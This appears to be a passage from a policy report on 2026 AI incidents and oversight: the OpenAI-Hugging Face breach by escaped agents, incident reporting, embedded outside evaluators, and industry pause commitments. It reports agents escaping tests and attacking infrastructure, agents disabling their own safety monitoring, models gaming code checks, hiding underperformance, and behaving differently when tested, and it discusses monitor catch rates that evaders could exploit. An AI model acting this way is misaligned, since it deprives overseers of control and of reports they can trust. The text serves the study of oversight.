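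A company may want to be sure what happened before it reports an incident, since an early report may be wrong. OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face breach several times. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, does not see these revisions as a failure, because dated corrections let readers follow what changed and why. With the same approach, OpenAI could have warned Australia in August with a short, provisional notice.

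OpenAI kept finding older cases. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more in September and announced a plan for reporting such events. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another group in October that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover or disclose them.

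By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, but California alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the larger number counts the times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, whether or not an attack succeeded. Many of these incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders can examine only about a third of them and must rely on the company's account of the rest.

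### One contractor, several developers

IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier report that the testing company Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular also tested Astra's hacking abilities for OpenAI. OpenAI says the incidents involving Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach, so the shared contractor doesn't explain that attack.

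Sharing a testing contractor can make each developer less likely to fail but make it more likely that they all fail together. Suppose three developers each run their own tests, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious mistake in a given year. On average there will be 0.3 failures a year, and the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1 per cent. If they instead hire one contractor with a 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake that would affect every client, the average falls to 0.15 failures a year, but the chance that all three fail rises to 5 per cent.

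Using the same specialist contractor can be sensible for each developer and still leave the industry open to simultaneous failures. It also means one correction can protect every client, but only if the contractor may tell all of them about a fault found at one. A confidentiality clause could prevent that. Developers could easily fix this by requiring such warnings in their contracts.

### Planning for failure

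Most of the response to the breach was improvised. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety frameworks make such improvisation likely, because they focus on preventing harm and contain little on how companies and governments should act together if prevention fails. Their triggers are also internal and sorted by type of danger, so a cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety procedures might fall between two categories.

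Mengesha argues that incentives discourage companies from preparing well for incidents. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby or limits its own freedom to act bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits from a better response. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague because this gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which people who preferred to cooperate still contributed too little to avert a disaster when they didn't know exactly how much was needed. Organisations may also fail to act together simply because they don't know one another's plans. Suppose a response works only if three organisations all take part. Each gives up 1 unit of value by taking part and gains 3 if the response succeeds. An organisation that thinks each of the others has a 50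 per cent chance of acting puts the chance of success at 25 per cent. Its expected gain is 0.75, less than the 1 it would give up, so it does nothing. If it puts each chance at 80 per cent, success is 64 per cent likely and the expected gain is 1.92, so it acts.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Lessons from the exercises and real incidents would inform new scenarios.

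For an attack like the one in July, the filings might look like this:

| Organisation | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running the test | An agent gets outside its test environment | Stop the run within 30 minutes, save the records, warn possible victims within a day |
| Company under attack | The intruder appears to be an AI agent | Send developers the details they need to check their own systems |
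| Other developers | A developer reports an escape | Search their own test records within a week |
| Government AI institute | Two organisations report related events | Bring them together the same day and keep a common timeline |

Comparing real filings could expose problems before an attack. For example, Hugging Face's plan might have relied on a commercial model to analyse the intrusion. A reviewer could have asked the developer whether the model would refuse the task, and arranged emergency access.

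Companies would need an incentive to file a plan. Mengesha suggests rewarding companies for good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

### Lessons from reactors and outbreaks

Countries rate nuclear events from 0 to 7 on the International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale, so officials abroad can quickly judge how serious one is. AI has no equivalent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their makers' intentions. When OpenAI rates an incident critical, governments have no common scale for comparing it with an incident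 at Anthropic.

The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency, even if the cause is not yet known. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to warn Australia soon after its discovery in August. The statutory deadlines described earlier are a step toward such a rule, but each covers only some developers and some events.

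These systems also have weaknesses that a similar system for AI would share. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the health rules lags behind their formal promises. A country that reports an outbreak promptly may also face travel bans, just as a developer that reports an escape may face a lawsuit.

AI incidents can be easier to hide than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. In 1986, a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, and an infectious disease eventually brings patients to hospitals in other countries. But an AI agent that reads a government database may leave no sign outside that government's logs and the developer's records. An AI reporting system therefore has to make companies search for incidents as well as report them.

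### Cost, secrecy and empty promises

Preparing for emergencies costs money even when nothing happens. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Suppose one such alert in 20 is real, and each unnecessary pause costs $1 million. The company would spend $19 million on false alarms for every real incident. That may be worth it to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but managers will feel pressure to relax the rule after a few months without a real incident.

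Plans can also help the wrong people. An attacker could learn which systems a company would shut down first, and a competitor could learn what would make the company stop training. Mengesha would publish the scenarios but show the plans only to organisations that need them.

In the California lawsuit, Bonta uses OpenAI's own safety promises and reports against it, so a lawyer may advise a company to file the vaguest plan it can. Restricted access may not solve this problem, but legislators could reduce it by protecting honest filings from use in court while leaving companies liable for the harm itself.

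Some recent evidence supports the objection about empty promises. According to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI described its 30-minute rule. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. The rule covers only the most severe alerts and may not have applied, but a written response plan still doesn't guarantee a fast response.

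Mengesha accepts that some organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that neat plans might create false confidence, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This is convincing only if the registry tests the plans, because a government that trusts an untested plan may prepare less. Exercises are therefore more important than the filings. A surprise drill would show within hours whether a developer could really stop a run in 30 minutes.

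### Does the change last?

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also isolated riskier work more thoroughly from the internet. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise the company's incident response.

Detection seems to have improved most. In the spring and summer, 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach. In September, OpenAI noticed an escape within minutes. Preventing bad behaviour has proved harder. In early October, two agents disabled parts of the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

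Other changes may be temporary. In November, Sam Altman said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work in what he called its first "safety sprint", according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). A better test of lasting change is how many of those engineers still do safety work a year later.

Altman also defended OpenAI's policy of releasing AI gradually, arguing that some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world. The breach only partly supports this argument. It revealed a risk that OpenAI had underestimated, but the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company never planned to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the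 infrastructure around it. OpenAI could have used more of its existing protections before the breach showed they were needed.

The first training pauses were short. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

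After the September escape, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until additional safeguards were in place, with no set end date. By 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was changing internal software, so the pause had either eased or never covered that work. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that training on that scale had resumed or was about to resume.

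The lawsuit could have a longer effect than OpenAI's own measures, though in November no court had yet tested its allegations. OpenAI can end a safety sprint or rewrite its response plan at any time, but if Bonta wins the order he wants, the company would need a judge's permission to drop the changes the order requires.

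## Can outsiders check what companies say about their models?

If a court orders OpenAI to change how it tests its agents, someone outside the company will have to check that it obeys. That will be hard, because a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models, chooses who examines that evidence and often has a say in what they publish. Regulators can't rely on claims they can't verify, and a rival developer won't slow down in return for a promise it doesn't believe.

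Developers have used outside testers for years. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. These testers mostly measured what a model could do and looked for gaps in its safeguards. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems.

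### Why isn't a test of the finished model enough?

Training can leave a model with a fault that tests of the final version miss. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, learns during training to cheat on programming tasks by altering the checks its code has to pass. A monitor catches some of these cases, and the developer penalises them. Heron may then stop cheating, or keep cheating in ways the monitor misses. Either way the alerts stop, and an outsider who runs a similar monitor on the finished model finds no cheating. To tell the two outcomes apart, the outsider needs earlier versions of the model and a record of how the developer responded to the alerts.

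Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models scheme against their developers, calls this kind of inquiry a training-run assessment. It can cover checkpoints (versions saved during training), transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in persuading developers that they need them. But a clean result on a final test would be just as ambiguous if another organization did the checking.

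A model can also recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave well during the test and differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises those too, so Apollo wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's inner workings.

Some dangerous models never become products. Pre-release testing would not have covered the internal prototype that played the main part in the Hugging Face breach.

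### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA reported that Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

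SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested Astra's biology safeguards, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic is also working out terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a lab that will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds details on Anthropic. In the table, a dash means the announcements, as quoted in the press, give no detail.

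| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
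| Staff | 6 | 6 | — | — | — |
| Duration | — | 4 months | — | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended for early 2027 | — |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees | — | Approved researchers | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
| Publication | METR decides | Two reports | Findings | Findings, except on internal-only models | Lessons as the work proceeds |
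| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object in public | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Payment | No fee | — | No fee | — | — |

METR can follow a lead from one part of Anthropic to another, while each of the four groups assessing OpenAI works on a question agreed beforehand. A narrow assessment can still be rigorous. METR's assessment of OpenAI covers only one training run, but within that run METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. According to thezvi, though, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. SB 53 doesn't require an outside check either.

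Anthropic's arrangement has its own gap, because a model's architecture can affect how well anyone can oversee it. Developers rely heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and a design that let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken that method. METR might notice the effect without being able to see the design responsible for it.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

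On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and would give them "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the November programme falls well short. She objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

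The lack of access to Slack matters because evaluators who see only the documents OpenAI selects are likely to miss the same things the company does. Before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI teams failed to connect the warning signs each had seen. An evaluator who could read both teams' messages might have made the connection.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

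No binding standard exists, but OpenAI had drafts to work from. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from the auditing institute AVERI that has four levels of assurance. A former OpenAI research leader launched AVERI in January 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, recommends a set of terms called AEF-1 and links to work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of its use.

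Anthropic had also given METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its programme. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI started cautiously, but not why it offered less than its chief executive had promised. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessments. The agreements may well satisfy that obligation, which is weaker than the chief executive's promise.

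### What would confirm one of Apollo's claims?

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use is perhaps the hardest to confirm, because no number of clean records can fully prove it, though a single clear attempt would refute it. Suppose Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal work, found no attempt, and could recognise every attempt it saw. It could then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 records in 10,000 contained one. If OpenAI's models produced a million such records, up to about 300 of them could still contain an attempt.

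That limit also depends on the share of attempts the method catches. If Apollo's method caught only 11 per cent, about the share that OpenAI's monitor caught when Astra was told to hide its underperformance, the same clean sample would allow about 2,700 attempts in a million records. Good support for the claim would therefore include a trial in which Apollo planted fake attempts to measure how many its method found. It would also include a random sample of records that no monitor had flagged, because the "flagged behaviors" in OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage can't show Apollo what the monitors missed.

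Two agents disabled parts of OpenAI's monitoring in October, which may already contradict the claim. The claim is false if they were trying to avoid oversight, but the incident may fall outside the definition if they removed the monitoring because it interfered with a task and didn't try to hide it. Apollo should decide what counts before it looks at the records, because otherwise any awkward case could lead to a dispute over the definition.

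OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Here it might ask Apollo to remove the number of records, the share of internal work under monitoring, or the percentage of planted attempts that the method caught. OpenAI could have a good reason, since the last figure would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. But without these numbers, readers can't tell whether "no attempts found" is compatible with 300 attempts or 2,700. Apollo could say that the redaction weakened the published case, but readers would have to trust Apollo.

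### How much can a small team examine?

The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had at most 18 working days on site between them. OpenAI first gave them two days each, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the AI agents they relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

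Six people with months of access can do more, but they also have more to examine. At five minutes each, the roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic scanned for escapes in the summer would take 11,750 hours to read. That would occupy a team of six for about a year and leave no time for training runs, incident reports or interviews. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security consultant Jacob Krell as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff.

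Evaluators can sample the records or use AI to search them. Both are sensible, but sampling can miss rare events, and an evaluator checking a company's models for deception would be unwise to use those same models for the search. A small team does better when it attacks a specific safeguard, because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness.

In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood showed that outsiders can check a company's safeguards. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that the two had found several ways agents could have avoided the company's monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

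OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently say where it had done so. The pilot evidently helped OpenAI improve its security but was much less help to outsiders trying to judge that security.

### What outside assessments have found so far

METR has publicly disagreed with a developer at least once. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR broader access later that year, which is some evidence that the criticism didn't end their relationship.

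The most detailed assessment published by December examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. But it involved a similar kind of access, including staff interviews and test results for unreleased models.

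METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the rate would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level.

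Access to people and internal data changed the answer in two ways. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A system card for one of Anthropic's public models had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

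According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's safety framework and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against the framework. An outside assessment can put pressure on a company to say whether it has crossed a threshold it set for itself. But Anthropic still decides whether it has, and Cotra's conclusion doesn't oblige it to do anything.

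### The case for keeping secrets

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its November conclusions. METR admitted that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would give away commercially sensitive information and a "roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

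That is a strong argument for hiding the methods, but companies can do so and still disclose how fast they are advancing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company needs to know its rival's speed but not its methods. METR's report gave Anthropic's competitors a rough idea of Anthropic's speed within a week of METR finishing its work. OpenAI's programme includes no comparable measurement, so Anthropic's rivals know more about its progress than Anthropic knows about theirs.

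Companies also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. In October, the two sides were discussing whether lab employees should watch embedded teams at work and whether to stop evaluators from working inside two labs at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The second restriction seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other evaluators have its experience. If lab employees observe the evaluators, their colleagues may not speak freely.

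The same report says that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

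An evaluator's right to disclose a redaction helps readers judge what a company has left out. Suppose 10 per cent of the passages in a report would embarrass the company, and it removes 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A reader who learns that a passage is missing should raise their estimate of the chance that it was embarrassing from 10 to 25 per cent. If the company can hide the removal, the reader doesn't know to be suspicious. If the evaluator can say that the missing passage supported the published conclusion, most of the suspicion disappears. In 2025, METR reviewed both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, so it could see what Anthropic had removed.

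A company can also influence a report without redacting it. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Even so, a change of emphasis can alter what a busy official takes from a long report, and unlike a redaction, it leaves no visible sign for readers to question.

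Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need secrecy too, because some test questions have to stay hidden. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to answer them, and a good score would then mean little. Secure computation can help by letting two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. MINT Research describes its use for a confidential biosecurity test, where the calculation took just over a minute.

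These methods work best when the evaluator has a fixed set of questions and needs only a score. They can't show whether employees ignored an alert or why the company resumed a test after an outage. Someone has to read records and talk to people to find that out, and the company has to trust that person with what they learn.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

More than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter when it appeared, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

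- Evaluators control what they write, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and have no significant other business with frontier developers. Developers don't own or govern them, and no payment depends on their findings.
- Developers admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak promptly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions follow a process with a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
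- Developers don't retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators keep their funding even after making them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to the last condition, though the ban on seeing model architecture goes beyond the exception the letter allows. OpenAI's agreements are much further from it. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted six weeks of limited access. Transluce may have judged that some access was better than none, but its decision suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power when the company can choose someone else.

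Apollo Research has published rules on conflicts of interest and secrecy. It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Excluding individuals helps if one researcher owns shares in a developer, but it doesn't address a conflict that affects the whole organisation, such as needing developers to invite it back.

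Goodfire may have that kind of conflict. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is a sign of independence, but a company that helps OpenAI debug its training is not well placed to tell the public whether that training is safe.

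Independent funding would remove some of the pressure on evaluators, but it would not end their dependence on the companies. For example, every developer could pay into a fund it didn't control, and the fund could pay the evaluators. METR already takes no fees, but it still depends on the companies' permission. It also accepts access and free use of models from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process without telling anyone, and that it avoided some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

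Assigning evaluators would reduce a company's power to pick a lenient one. Suppose five qualified evaluators have a 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent chance, respectively, of reporting a particular serious problem. A company that knows this and wants a favourable report would choose the first. Random assignment would raise the chance to 70 per cent on average. Having two evaluators examine the same question would raise it further. If they miss problems independently, the chance that at least one reports the problem is 80 per cent for the two most lenient evaluators and averages 91.5 per cent for a random pair.

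OpenAI appointed four groups, but they cover mostly different subjects, so if one misses a fault, another is unlikely to catch it. Asking METR and Apollo to examine some of the same records would cost more. It might also produce conflicting reports, which would be useful, according to the letter.

If evaluators were assigned to companies at random, a biology question might go to a cybersecurity team. Someone would therefore have to rate evaluators' skills, which would give developers a reason to influence the ratings. Companies might also share less with an evaluator they hadn't chosen. Anthropic's plan for a federal law includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, but Anthropic itself chose METR to begin its embedded programme. A legal right of access would give assigned evaluators more power to demand information, and the European AI Office already has such a right for models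 within its jurisdiction.

### What employees can add

An employee can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. That is especially useful when a company keeps millions of records and a six-person team has four months. For example, OpenAI staff who knew about the early signs in May could have told the Hugging Face investigators to ask for records from before July.

Apollo's agreement makes such tips difficult. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern in confidence and Apollo may never get the chance to investigate it. Apollo also can't publish what it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That rule is more reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or see only part of what happened. Apollo can also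 report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may discourage staff further. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. All three have reason to be critical of OpenAI, and the company may have had good grounds to dismiss them, but employees who saw this happen will probably still hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions fully.

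Companies can also silence former employees through contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements required departing staff to keep quiet and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said the company had removed those clauses. SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors and may not cover an embedded evaluator on METR's payroll. Such evaluators depend on whatever protection against lawsuits their contracts provide.

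The day before Anthropic announced its programme, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee could describe a concern in confidence, and the evaluator could request the logs that would confirm or disprove it. The company wouldn't know which employee had prompted the request, and it could still redact trade secrets from the final report.

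## Can competing companies bind themselves to slow down?

In 2026, the leading AI developers said repeatedly that they might need to slow down. A company can promise to slow down whatever its rivals do, promise to slow down if they do, or sign an agreement with them. An employee or evaluator can reveal that a company has broken its promise, but the company may lose little as a result.

| Commitment | Example | Who can check it | What breaking it costs |
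|---|---|---|---|
| Promise by one company | Anthropic's pledge, until February 2026, to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Its own staff and any evaluators it admits | Reputation, and perhaps a fine or lawsuit, though the company can usually rewrite the promise first |
| Promise that depends on rivals | Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did | Someone with access to every company | Very little, because the company can say that a rival didn't meet the condition |
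| Agreement among rivals | A contract to pause together when a model fails a test | The parties or a shared auditor | Whatever the contract says, unless a court finds the contract illegal |

If two companies each promise to slow down when the other does, both keep their word even if neither ever slows. For these promises to be useful, the companies need a way to check each other's speed and a start date, and once they settle on a date, they have made a joint agreement.

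For years, OpenAI's charter has promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be. OpenAI would also need the other project's consent to assist it, so keeping the promise would probably require an agreement with a competitor.

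### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Other companies later adopted their own safety frameworks, but Anthropic's was the best-known promise by a developer to stop.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on disclosure, through roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports.

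Anthropic explained its thinking about unilateral pauses more fully in a June essay on AI systems that build their own successors. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Critics saw a retreat, and the publication Transformer headlined its article on the new policy "The end of voluntary pauses".

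The race models partly support Anthropic's reasoning. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone achieves only about 27 per cent of what a common rule would. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competitors are close behind, and in Armstrong's model close races are the most dangerous. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September, so the condition might not excuse it as often as its critics feared.

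Dropping the pledge doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors, who valued it at $1.3 trillion nine months later. The risk reports have helped outsiders, since METR used one to challenge Anthropic's conclusions in public.

Companies have also paused without promising to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026), the heads of both companies cited such decisions when they called for stricter rules on 30 November. But each company chose when its own pauses would end.

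### How well did companies keep earlier promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments to grade each company on the evidence it had made public.

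OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. That is unfair to the company, but the score is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the company's promises, because a rival can't respond to precautions it doesn't know about.

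None of the eight commitments asked a company to give up speed, so the scores probably overstate how well companies would keep a promise to slow down. Direct requests to slow down have fared worse. In 2023, no developer paused after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months.

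### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has four layers of control:

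- Each company monitors its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter systems they shouldn't.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor assesses the same controls independently.
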